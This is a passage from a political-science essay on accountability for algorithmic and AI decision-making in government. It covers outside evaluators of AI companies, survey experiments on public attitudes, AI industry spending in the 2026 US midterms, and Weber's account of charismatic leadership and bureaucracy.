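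| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Control over publication | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

These assessors can discover things that a company would not volunteer or has not noticed, which partly meets Bovens's first condition. They can also question people who know the answers. The limits on publication look reasonable for trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but readers cannot judge what a redaction hides. A request for delay might matter more than it seems, since a warning about a model is most useful before the company releases it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

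The third condition is almost entirely missing. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners work for an authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish what it finds. No voter or legislature appoints METR, and it entered the company on terms the company agreed to. Assessors could work more like an ombudsman if a law required companies to admit them and to answer their findings before a regulator. Without such a law, assessors' access and executives' promises to keep people in control of AI both depend on the companies' goodwill.

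### Is the state more dangerous than the company?

Defenders of private companies reply that this comparison is unfair, because Bovens's definition makes it easy to overlook some of the forums firms answer to. Customers can leave, courts can award damages and regulators can impose fines. The Court of Justice of the EU made Dun & Bradstreet explain a credit assessment over a phone contract, and nobody has obtained a comparable explanation from the Pentagon about Minab. Governments can also imprison, deport and kill people, which marketplaces cannot. Anyone who fears what a government might do with AI has some reason to want companies that can refuse the government's demands. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies.

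The Anthropic dispute supports part of this reply. Judges are reluctant to second-guess a security agency, and in April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases in wartime. If the government can do this much to a large company over a contract term, it can do worse to people who are less able to fight it in court.

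But the market did not protect the public in that dispute. The customer was the government, which wanted fewer limits and said other suppliers were willing to sell on those terms. As with PredPol, the people the software might watch or target were not its customers. Courts are more useful, but they help some litigants much more than others. Fifteen outside briefs accompanied Anthropic's case in Washington, including one from 149 former judges, while a claimant whose payment has been stopped will struggle to find even one legal aid lawyer.

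A company strong enough to refuse a surveillance order may also be able to refuse a safety inspection. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent, despite their talk of democracy. Whether or not Torres's alarm is justified, private companies are a check on the state only as long as something also checks them.

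The reply is right that the state's worst abuses are probably worse than a company's. But leaving control with companies doesn't necessarily reduce the danger from the state, because security agencies buy their systems from those same companies. After a failure, the agency can say that the model's workings belong to the vendor, and the vendor can say that the model's use is classified, so legislators may learn nothing from either. Congress could close this gap by requiring, as a condition of every purchase, that its auditors be allowed to examine the vendor's tests and the agency's records of use together, in secret if necessary.

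## What do voters accept, and can elections enforce it?

Members of Congress are more likely to demand a vendor's tests and an agency's records if they think their voters care. Researchers have studied public opinion of algorithmic decision-making mostly by asking people to react to invented scenarios, which measures only perceived legitimacy. The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave voters a chance to act on such opinions. Groups funded by the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign.

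### Politicians, an algorithm or both

For *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich recruited 572 people from a German-language online panel in April 2019 and had them read about how the EU divides up its annual budget. One group read that EU politicians decided, as they do now. Another read that an algorithm decided alone, and the rest read that an algorithm made proposals which politicians then passed. Everyone saw the same chart of spending, so only the description of the process differed. Participants answered on five-point scales, and the table compares ratings of the two processes involving an algorithm with ratings of politicians deciding alone.

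| What people rated | Algorithm alone | Algorithm proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say in the decision (input legitimacy) | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Fairness of the process (throughput legitimacy) | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| Likelihood of reaching the budget's goals (output legitimacy) | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
| Acceptance of the decision (output legitimacy) | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

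The algorithm scored worse than the politicians on results, although spending was identical and the researchers had expected it to score better. It also scored lower on how much say citizens have, where the politicians themselves scored only 1.90 out of 5.

Involving politicians removed most of the penalty. A government might therefore win acceptance for a system with the nominal oversight that Green criticises.

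The sample was not representative. Participants were unpaid volunteers, and 59% had been through higher education. Budgeting is also an unusually political task to give to software, because dividing money between farms and research means deciding which matters more.

### Failure by success

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked about more routine work. They showed 1,198 people in the UK three short descriptions, one each about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Each description was randomly assigned one of three versions, in which officials did the work, AI did it with clear benefits, or AI did it with the same benefits and a warning. After each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense of lost control on seven-point scales. One statement about control was that "anonymous forces" made the decisions affecting their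 lives.

| What people read | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, but the state comes to depend on AI | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to challenge | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to understand | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Even a purely favourable description made people feel they had less control. After reading a warning, about two-thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI.

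Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success". A government introduces AI, services improve and trust rises, so the government introduces more. As AI spreads, people learn that officials cannot manage without it, that nobody can explain its decisions or that complaints change nothing. Trust then falls below its starting point, and by that time the government may have lost the staff it would need to run services without AI.

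The experiment compared reactions to different texts within a few minutes and did not follow anybody through that sequence, so failure by success remains a prediction. None of the texts included a warning about human officials, and a paragraph about clerks who lose files and ignore appeals might also have reduced trust. One of the two questions about trust was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and a description of efficient software was likely to make the answers more favourable.

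The results still give ministers who want to be popular a reason to leave out the risks, which citizens need to hear about to judge the system. Ministers can expect a modest gain in trust if they describe only the benefits, and a larger loss if they disclose the risks.

### When the other party governs

People may also judge software by whom it would replace. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) surveyed about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 on whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. The researchers could truthfully present Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, as either party's choice because President Trump, a Republican, had appointed him and President Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him.

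People who read that the other party's president had appointed Powell supported AI more than people who read that their own party's president had. Among those who changed their view of Powell because of the message, support rose by over 45%. Some people seem to regard AI as a neutral decision-maker and to want it most when they think the other party is in charge.

That kind of support may not last, since a Republican who favours the algorithm under a Democratic president may want it gone once a Republican takes office. While it lasts, it may also weaken opposition, because the people with the strongest motive to watch a government closely would be the most willing to let software take over from it.

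König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, found little sign that discontent drives people towards AI. He surveyed 1,115 Germans about using it for administrative tasks, for advising politicians and for replacing them. Only routine administration scored above the scale's midpoint. For administration and advice, people's general optimism about AI mattered most, and their idea of democracy hardly mattered.

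Support for replacing politicians with AI did vary with people's idea of democracy. It was lower among people who valued open disagreement and the chance to contest decisions, and among those with a populist view, who wanted politics to carry out one true popular will. It was higher among people who wanted politicians left alone to govern, or who wanted politics to follow whatever citizens currently demand. Supporters of technocracy, or rule by experts, were no keener on AI than anyone else. König suggests they were thinking of human experts.

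The German survey measured associations at one point in time, so it cannot establish that ideas about democracy cause views about AI. Its results are still compatible with those of the American experiment, because disappointment with politicians in general is different from fear of a particular opponent, and setting interest rates looks more technical than running a country.

The wording of a question can strongly affect the answers. Other surveys suggested that about half of Europeans would give some parliamentary seats to AI. But their question combined this with cutting the number of members of parliament, as König points out, so some respondents may just have wanted fewer politicians.

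### Working for an algorithm

In February 2023, researchers recruited American workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to test whether experience changes people's minds. The workers could get either a $3 task that supposedly required seeing "the bigger picture" or a $1 task. Some were told that an algorithm had assigned their task, and others that a named member of staff had. In fact, the tasks were assigned at random, and everyone did the same work.

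Days later, 1,502 of them answered a survey that appeared to come from a different employer. Neither having an algorithm as a boss nor being turned down by it had made any difference to their support for government algorithms in areas such as parole, food stamps and visas. Those the algorithm assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort, which shows that the workers had noticed it.

The workers' job was to rate experts' comments about AI, and reading them changed some workers' minds. Those who rated mostly favourable comments became slightly more supportive of government use of AI, even if they had been sceptical before. Mostly critical comments made supporters less enthusiastic but hardly affected sceptics. Neither kind changed opinions much on punishments such as refusing parole.

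### What people want from regulation

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the broadest of these experiments. In December 2025, the researchers showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal prioritized safety or innovation, relied on governments or companies, and worked at the national or international level.

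People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56% to 44%). This preference was clear in every country except China, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. People also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but by only about a quarter of the 12-point margin. For AI at work, they had no clear preference between governments and companies.

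Americans also put safety first, and Lundgren and Tallberg judge that, of the approaches they compared, the US one is the least consistent with public preferences. But a preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and many in the majority may not feel strongly about it.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies disagree most about whether people think AI improves government. The British respondents trusted the government more when they read about AI's benefits, while the German-speaking respondents expected worse results from an algorithm. The British texts promised better routine services, whereas the German-speaking respondents were asked about an EU budget that was the same no matter who or what drew it up. Together, the results suggest that people believe software has benefits when they are told about them, but do not otherwise assume that it has any.

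Favourable information had a larger effect than warnings on the American workers, while the reverse was true of the British respondents. The workers read general comments about AI and gave their opinions days later. The British respondents read specific warnings about their own government and answered at once, which probably produces a stronger reaction.

Party also seems to matter in one study and not in others. The American workers' views on government algorithms did not differ by party, and ideology made no difference to preferences for regulation in the seven countries. A likely explanation is that people had no party line to follow on AI itself but cared whose appointee it would replace. Views on AI may divide by party as politicians take sides.

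All the studies that used invented scenarios also share some limits. Wuttke and colleagues kept respondents on each description for at least 30 seconds so they had time to read it, but no government can make voters read about its fraud score. Nobody in the experiments lost an income, and no minister answered the criticism. Most importantly, respondents gave up nothing by choosing the safer of two proposals, whereas a voter may have to choose between a candidate who agrees with her about AI and one who promises cheaper groceries.

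### From a stopped payment to a vote

Voters can punish a government for a harmful system only if they notice the harm, attribute it to someone on the ballot and care about it more than their other reasons for voting. A man whose unemployment benefit stops will notice the missing money, but he may not learn that software flagged him or that it wrongly flagged thousands of others.

Attribution is harder, because only a few of the many people behind the fraud score ever face an election, and the minister who bought it may have left office years ago. In American midterms, the president, who directs the federal agencies and the armed forces, is not on the ballot, so voters can only punish his party. The experiment with the algorithmic boss also suggests that people who resent a decision by software may not connect it with public policy, although losing a $2 bonus from a private employer is a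 much weaker test than losing a benefit.

Even if claimants notice the harm and blame the right people, there may be too few of them to change the result of an election. Suppose the fraud score wrongly flags 4,950 people in a state with 5 million voters, and all of them switch from the governor's party to the opposition. The gap between the parties would change by 9,900 votes, or about 0.2% of the total. That would decide only a very close race, so claimants would usually need other voters to care about the harm too.

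The earlier scandals give little sign that elections enforce voters' standards. Australians re-elected Scott Morrison's government in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running, and Dutch voters returned Mark Rutte to office after the childcare benefits scandal. An election did more to establish the facts afterwards, since Labor's victory in 2022 led to Australia's royal commission into Robodebt.

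### How much did AI matter to voters in 2026?

How much voters appear to care about AI depends on how pollsters ask. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports that 81% of American voters think it essential or important that 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. But when Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters in June to name the biggest issue facing the country, 1% chose AI and another 3% put it second. The cost of living was among the top two issues for 46%, and political corruption for 29%.

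The two results are compatible. A voter can sincerely want a plan for AI and still choose a candidate because of the price of food. The ranking matters more for electoral accountability, because a voter has only one vote in each race to express all her opinions.

The pattern was similar on election day, when about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which reports on a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. Some of those worried about democracy may have had government surveillance or AI in mind, but a legislator cannot learn from such a broad answer which system to investigate.

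### Where the AI money went

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. They worked mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The $250 million figure in some headlines also includes cryptocurrency industry spending.

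The AI industry was divided. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wanted light regulation and one set of national rules to override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. According to figures cited by Fortune (2026), groups favoring safety had spent nearly $28 million by June, and groups favoring faster development had spent $22 million.

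The biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so even this expensive race did not give voters a clear choice between regulating AI and leaving it alone.

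Both networks then became more cautious. A few days before the general election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Much of the rest went to primaries, and Leading the Future's general-election money went mostly to safe seats.

Backing safe candidates makes a group look powerful. CNBC reported during the primary season that 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had already won their primaries. The cryptocurrency industry's main network boasted of a similar record of 86 wins in 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were and found that the network had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

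Political Bytes (2026), a news digest, reported in February that advertisements from groups funded by the AI industry rarely mentioned AI and focused on subjects such as immigration and health care. If that pattern lasted, many voters saw the advertisements without learning where the candidates stood on AI.

### Party or technology?

In the competitive races, candidates backed by AI money mostly lost. The results in the table come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and the higher figure for South Carolina comes from Stan. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

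| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican in the primary | Democrat |
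| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican in the primary | Republican |

Party explains the election results better than AI policy does, so they only weakly support Public First's claim that the election was "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats beat a candidate backed by supporters of light regulation in South Carolina and one backed by supporters of stronger safeguards in Alabama. It was a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress, and most of the money in these races had been spent backing Republicans.

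*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over AI data centres helped Democrats win key races. In South Carolina the winner, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (CBS News, 2026) instead attributes the Republicans' losses to economic issues. Both may be partly right, since AI could have swung a few close races while prices decided most races. But AI ranked low in the June poll, so the economic explanation is more convincing for the country as a whole.

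Voters were much clearer when asked directly on the ballot. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day, according to Stan. Those votes met all the conditions for accountability. People can easily notice plans for a huge building nearby, the ballot named the project, and voters could oppose it without giving up a preferred party or economic policy. Fraud scores are much less visible, and voters rarely get to decide on one separately. The measures are therefore evidence that voters can stop a visible local project, but not that they can control how a benefits office makes decisions.

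Elections can still improve oversight indirectly. The new Democratic majority will take over the congressional committees in January 2027 and can then summon the officials who had not released the findings on the Minab school strike. A voter who chose a Democrat because of grocery prices helped make this possible, even if she had never heard of Maven. Committee members must decide how much time to spend on a subject that one voter in 100 called the country's biggest issue.

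## Why might rule by algorithm strengthen the appeal of a charismatic leader?

Few people vote on how a benefits office makes decisions, but most can form an opinion of a candidate who promises to take charge of it. The German sociologist Max Weber, writing when government ran on clerks and paper files, expected bureaucracy to keep growing. Towards the end of the First World War, he argued that a leader chosen by the people could help control it. He also thought that such a leader would need controlling, and that parliament should do much of that work.

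### Three reasons to obey

In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber described three types of authority, based on tradition, legality and charisma. People obey a traditional ruler, such as a patriarch or a prince, because custom has put his position beyond question. Under legal authority, they obey an official because a valid law gives her office the power to decide, and they no longer owe her obedience once she leaves it. Charismatic authority rests on followers' devotion to a leader, such as a prophet, a warlord or a great demagogue, who they believe has extraordinary gifts.

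Traditional, legal and charismatic rulers might respond differently to a man who asks for help because his benefit has stopped, though real governments mix all three kinds of rule. A traditional lord might feed him because lords have always fed the village poor. A legal official would pay him if he met the conditions in the statute. A charismatic leader might hear his story at a rally and order the payment immediately, whatever the statute required.

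Charisma also depends on circumstances. Barisione (2023), in *Reviving Metapersonal Charisma in Max Weber*, collects passages in which Weber described charisma as activated by a crisis. A village magician has little influence until there is a drought, and a warlord has little until an enemy attacks. If Barisione is right, algorithmic government could help charismatic leaders even if politicians became no more gifted. But many people would have to experience its effects as a crisis, and a mistaken letter about a benefit is a crisis mainly for the person who receives it.

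### The judge as a machine

Weber's account of bureaucracy can read like a description of software. *Parliament and Government in Germany* (1918) argues that modern businesses need courts and offices whose decisions they can predict, as they predict the performance of a machine. Weber contrasted this with "cadi justice", named after the title of an Islamic judge, in which the judge decides each case by a personal sense of fairness. In a bureaucratic state, he wrote, the judge becomes a "paragraph-machine" (a paragraph is a numbered section of a statute) that takes in documents and fees and produces a judgment with more or less valid reasons.

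Weber thought predictability was the great advantage of impersonal rule, at least for businesses. A program that issues bus passes by checking a date and an address is almost completely impersonal and predictable. A learned fraud score is impersonal, because no official's mood affects it, but the claimant cannot work out the result in advance and may never learn the reasons for it.

Weber thought office work was excellent training for administration but poor training for political leadership. Politics is a struggle, he argued, whereas officials win promotion by complying with the organisation and keeping their superiors comfortable. The whole apparatus works for whoever controls the money, files and weapons its members need, much as a factory works for its owner, so someone outside it has to set its aims and answer for them. In Germany, official secrecy made that harder, and Weber accused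 senior officials of fighting to keep parliament ignorant.

### A leader to control officials, and a parliament to control the leader

Weber's first remedy was a stronger parliament. The Reichstag, the parliament of the German Empire, could obstruct a government but did not choose one, and a member who took a leading government office lost influence in his own party. Weber wanted full-time members with offices, staff and good information. He thought only the training they got from intensive committee work could produce responsible leaders instead of "mere demagogues and amateurs". This training would also help parliament control the administration, since a member who has spent years questioning officials knows which papers to ask for.

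Weber did not expect parliament to keep the choice of leader to itself. In a mass democracy, a politician can win power by gaining the public's trust directly. Weber called this tendency Caesarism and saw it in every democracy. Its typical instrument is the plebiscite, a popular vote that he described as a confession of belief in one person's vocation to lead. His examples included Napoleon III, American presidents and Britain's wartime prime minister. His clearest example of a popular leader bringing an administration under control comes from the great American cities, where, he wrote, only "plebiscitary city dictators" had tamed corruption, because voters trusted them to choose their own administrators.

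Parliament still had five jobs to do in relation to such a leader:

- keep the leader's power stable
- keep that power under control
- preserve citizens' legal protections against the leader
- let politicians who seek the public's trust prove their abilities in parliamentary work
- remove the leader peacefully once the public's trust has gone

Devotion to a leader doesn't end on a set date, so without the last of these, followers who changed their minds would have no orderly way to act on it.

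After the German monarchy fell in November 1918, Weber relied more heavily on the leader. In a newspaper article of February 1919, he argued that the people should elect the president directly. A president backed by millions of votes could unify the administration and stand up to a parliament that Weber expected to be full of interest groups' paid secretaries. The president could delay laws, dissolve parliament or call a referendum. But ministers would still depend on parliament's confidence, and Weber wanted the threat of the gallows to deter the president from tampering with the laws.

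Scholars still argue about how dangerous Weber's idea of charismatic leadership was. Barisione finds some truth in the historian Wolfgang Mommsen's charge that it came close to what fascists later practised. Two of Weber's former students, Carl Schmitt and Roberto Michels, ended up supporting Nazism and Italian fascism respectively. Eliaeson, in *Between Ratio and Charisma*, notes that some have treated Weber as a hero who might have saved Germany from disaster, and others as typical of intellectuals who did not see the dangers of authoritarian rule. Vien, in *Max Weber's Parliamentary Democracy*, complains that Mommsen and others have neglected Weber's concern for parliament. Weber's 1918 text supports Vien's complaint, since it gives parliament five jobs. Anyone who quotes Weber in favour of a strong leader against the bureaucracy should also quote that list.

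### What populists and technocrats share

The political scientist Cas Mudde called populism a "thin-centered ideology", meaning that it sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite but has few policies of its own (Demirci, 2025, *Leader cult, charisma, and political legitimacy*). Technocracy, or rule by experts, looks like the opposite of populism, and supporters of each offer it as a cure for the other.

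Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti argue in their book *Technopopulism* that populism and technocracy are both opposed to party democracy, with its slow bargaining between parties and institutions. As parties have weakened over the past half-century, political competition has come to combine appeals to the people with claims to competence. The "techno" in the title refers to technocracy rather than technology, but a dispute over a fraud score illustrates the argument. A technocrat and a populist might both say there is nothing to debate, the technocrat because the score finds cheats better than any politician could, and the populist because ordinary people already know who the cheats are. Neither position leaves much room for an opposition party that wants to know how many honest claimants lost their income.

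In IWMPost's *Digital Governance*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker thinks constant digital connection feeds populism by letting leaders and followers bypass parties and the press. Disaffected people can find one another more easily, and lists of trending topics make popular topics more popular. Competition for attention also rewards politicians whose style is confrontational, emotional and simple. But the same technology also feeds technocracy, because governing by algorithm relies on specialised knowledge and its supporters tend to turn political problems into technical ones.

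Brubaker notes that trained experts held the knowledge behind older forms of technocracy, whereas now it sits in code and data. This change may matter for charisma. A central banker is an identifiable person whom a populist can attack as a member of the elite, but a politician who wants to campaign against an algorithm's fraud score has to find a person or a company to represent it.

Brubaker's argument also suggests a gap in Weber's safeguards. A leader who reaches millions of voters through their phones can build a following without years of committee work, so parliament may never test him.

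However, the software that spreads a leader's speeches is usually separate from the software that stops benefit payments. A leader could gain a great deal from social media even if nobody minded how the benefits office worked. Populism and algorithmic government could therefore grow at the same time without either causing the other.

### From a stopped payment to a strong leader

The claim that algorithmic government itself helps charismatic leaders involves four steps:

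1. Software replaces officials' judgement, so decisions become impersonal.
2. Officials, ministers and vendors can each point to somebody else, so nobody takes the blame.
3. People conclude that neither they nor anyone they elected is in control.
4. A leader offers a face they can recognise and a will that can overrule the machine.

No study appears to show that algorithmic government causes support for strong leaders. Researchers have tested parts of the argument separately, and there is the least evidence for the last step.

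Software makes decisions more impersonal, but they were becoming so long before computers, as Weber's paragraph-machine shows. The way software treats unusual cases may be newer. In Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Jason Anastasopoulos, who studies public administration at the University of Georgia, says that AI systems judge people by past data and statistical averages, so they handle typical cases well and unusual ones badly. He calls this "automated majoritarianism". The people whom such a system fails will feel its impersonality most, but on this account they are a minority. Most claimants may find a quick, correct payment no more alienating than a queue. For the first step to affect an election, people whom the system serves well would have to care about those it fails.

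The second step confuses establishing who did what with blaming somebody. Long chains of vendors and departments make the first hard, but people can blame somebody without an accurate account. English pupils protested outside the education ministry without waiting for an inquiry into the A-level model. Uncertainty about blame may also lead people to sue, vote for the ordinary opposition or do nothing. It helps populists only if people decide that the whole elite is guilty, and nobody seems to have measured how often an automated decision leads them to that conclusion.

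The third step has better support, because British respondents in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment felt less in control even after reading a favourable account of government AI. But people who feel this way do not necessarily want a strong leader. In the American experiment on interest rates, distrust of an official linked to the other party made a machine more attractive instead. König's German survey found that people with a populist view of democracy were less willing than others to replace politicians with AI. This finding fits the fourth step, but it cannot show that AI turned anyone into a populist.

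Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closer to testing whether politicians can exploit such feelings. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, and the rest read none. The pessimistic statement warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. Everyone could then support a petition on Change.org.

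Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition, so a politician could have appealed to widespread discontent. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. But the other two statements lowered the share willing to sign by about three points, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation overall. Politicisation also reduced support for the petitions at either extreme. The researchers think this helps to explain why party leaders have been reluctant to campaign on AI.

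The experiment is evidence against an easy backlash, but it did not test the effect of a leader's charisma. The researchers presented the statements as fictitious so that respondents would not take them for a real politician's speech. A gifted speaker might get a very different response with the same words. The statements also dealt with the economy rather than decisions by public agencies.

In a direct test, researchers would tell some people that software had wrongly stopped a payment and others that a clerk had. They would then ask everyone about a candidate who promised to overrule parliament and the courts to put things right. The comparison with the clerk is essential because bad government of any kind may make such a candidate more appealing.

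### Fear for jobs and trust in democracy

AI may also damage trust in democracy through its effect on jobs, whether or not governments use it to make decisions. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaces jobs were less satisfied with democracy, and less politically engaged with technology, than those who thought it creates them. The link remained after the researchers controlled for people's politics, social background and attitudes to technology.

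The public as a whole leaned slightly towards the gloomier view. The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy Before Job Loss Even*. *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (Tognetti, 2026) reports that the survey took place in April and May 2021. That was more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed a good deal since.

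To test for cause and effect, the researchers also ran an experiment with 1,202 people in Britain and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI either replaces jobs or creates them. Those who read that it replaces jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI. ScienceBlog calls the effect "very large" but gives no figure.

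Both groups read a prediction, so comparing them does not show how much the gloomy version lowered trust and how much the hopeful one raised it. The study also did not examine why the predictions affected trust, according to the University of Vienna, where two of the researchers work. Participants may have doubted that democracies can protect workers, or may just have felt worse about everything after reading bad news.

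The outcomes were trust and engagement, not support for strong leaders. Lower trust in democracy might make people more open to a leader who scorns its institutions, but a charismatic leader also needs followers who turn up, and these participants were less willing to take part in politics. People who withdraw from politics may put up little resistance to such a leader but also show him little enthusiasm.

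### Could AI widen populism's base?

Anastasopoulos expects AI to help populist leaders in two ways. If people consider AI's decisions unfair, there could be a backlash, which leaders could exploit by promising to return to the time before AI made such decisions. AI could also bring populists new supporters. Earlier machines mostly displaced manual workers, he told Gultasli, but AI also threatens intellectual and highly skilled work. Populists who have focused on the working class might then recruit accountants, translators and junior lawyers.

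Some evidence links fear of AI to support for policies many populists already offer. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that 37.5% of respondents expected a range of harmful economic effects, including fewer jobs and lower wages. Almost as many, 33.5%, thought AI would complement workers' skills and benefit firms and consumers in at least some ways. The pessimists favoured taxing and regulating AI, and also restricting immigration. A politician who already campaigns against immigration could therefore campaign against AI too. But the pessimists may have wanted less immigration before they heard of AI, so their fear of it may not have won populists any new supporters.

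The forecast about skilled workers remains untested. Battiston and colleagues found that people were slightly less pessimistic about AI's effect on highly skilled jobs than on low-skilled ones, so the public did not yet see AI as mainly a threat to professionals. Skilled workers who lose their jobs may also be able to complain through professional bodies and political contacts, and could press an existing party for retraining or compensation.

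Anastasopoulos thinks populists may also embrace AI. In countries where people deeply distrust bureaucrats, a populist could promise to replace them with software, and he thinks some leaders already come close to this "algorithmic" populism. If so, some populists could campaign against AI while others use it against officials.

### Other explanations

Populism does not need a charismatic leader. Barisione quotes the political scientists Mudde and Kaltwasser, who see an affinity between populism and strong leaders but say populism "can exist without the latter". Demirci cites research that finds large differences in charisma among populist leaders. A backlash against algorithmic government could therefore help a populist party whose leader lacks charisma, or a local protest movement with no leader.

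People can also attribute charisma to something other than a heroic politician. Weber wrote of office charisma, which people attribute to a position, such as priest or judge, regardless of who holds it. Someone who distrusts an algorithm's fraud score might want a judge to hear her case, which would strengthen the institutions that restrain leaders. Since charisma depends on what followers believe, some people may also attribute it to the founder of an AI company, or to the AI itself.

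*Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, in which 25% favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. *Synthetic political actors* examines ten candidates and parties built around AI, including AI Steve, whose campaign promised a candidate who would respond continuously to voters' feedback. This promise resembles the service of an attentive office more than the appeal of Weber's prophet or warlord, so these projects are weak evidence that people find machines charismatic. But they show that some politicians offer AI as a remedy for poor representation, a complaint populists also campaign on.

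Other causes of populism have much stronger evidence behind them. Demirci summarises work that blames mainstream parties for becoming too similar and neglecting their role as representatives, which left many voters feeling that nobody spoke for them. Economic shocks also matter, but their effects differ. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research which found that automation and AI did not increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers the way offshoring did. One reason may be that people find it easier to be angry about a factory moving abroad than about a computer program.

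The timing also counts against a large role for algorithms. Populist leaders had become prominent in many democracies before governments made much use of AI models, and Weber wrote about the appeal of popular leaders in 1918. Algorithmic decisions could still add to an existing grievance. Someone who already believes no party listens to him may take an unexplained refusal as proof, while someone who trusts the courts may just file an appeal.

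## Does a leader who promises human control restore accountability?

Suppose a candidate hears about the man whose unemployment benefit stopped, promises that people will decide such cases again, and wins. She orders the agency to pay him, but she may also keep the fraud score, have the vendor report directly to her office, and set the threshold herself.

A leader who can direct a system, overrule it and switch it off has established human control. Democratic control also requires that the people the system affects can find out, through parliament, the courts or the press, how their leaders use it, and can remove leaders who use it badly. A dictator whose software carries out every order has human control but no democratic control. By Bovens's definition, a leader adds to accountability only if she has to give a forum information, answer its questions and risk consequences, and a promise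 to take charge doesn't guarantee any of these.

### One person to blame

There is a democratic defence of putting one person in charge. In 1788 Alexander Hamilton, arguing for the new US Constitution in the *Federalist* essays, preferred a single president to an executive council because members of a council can blame one another until the public no longer knows whom to punish. This is the problem of many hands that Bovens describes, and with algorithmic decisions the software vendor is one more party to blame. If a leader publicly takes responsibility for the fraud score, voters at least know whom to hold accountable.

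A leader may also be willing to overrule experts, as English ministers did when they abandoned the exam regulator's A-level model. They were deciding how much unfairness to individual pupils the country should tolerate to keep grades stable, which is a political question. A determined minister could similarly have stopped Robodebt years earlier with one instruction.

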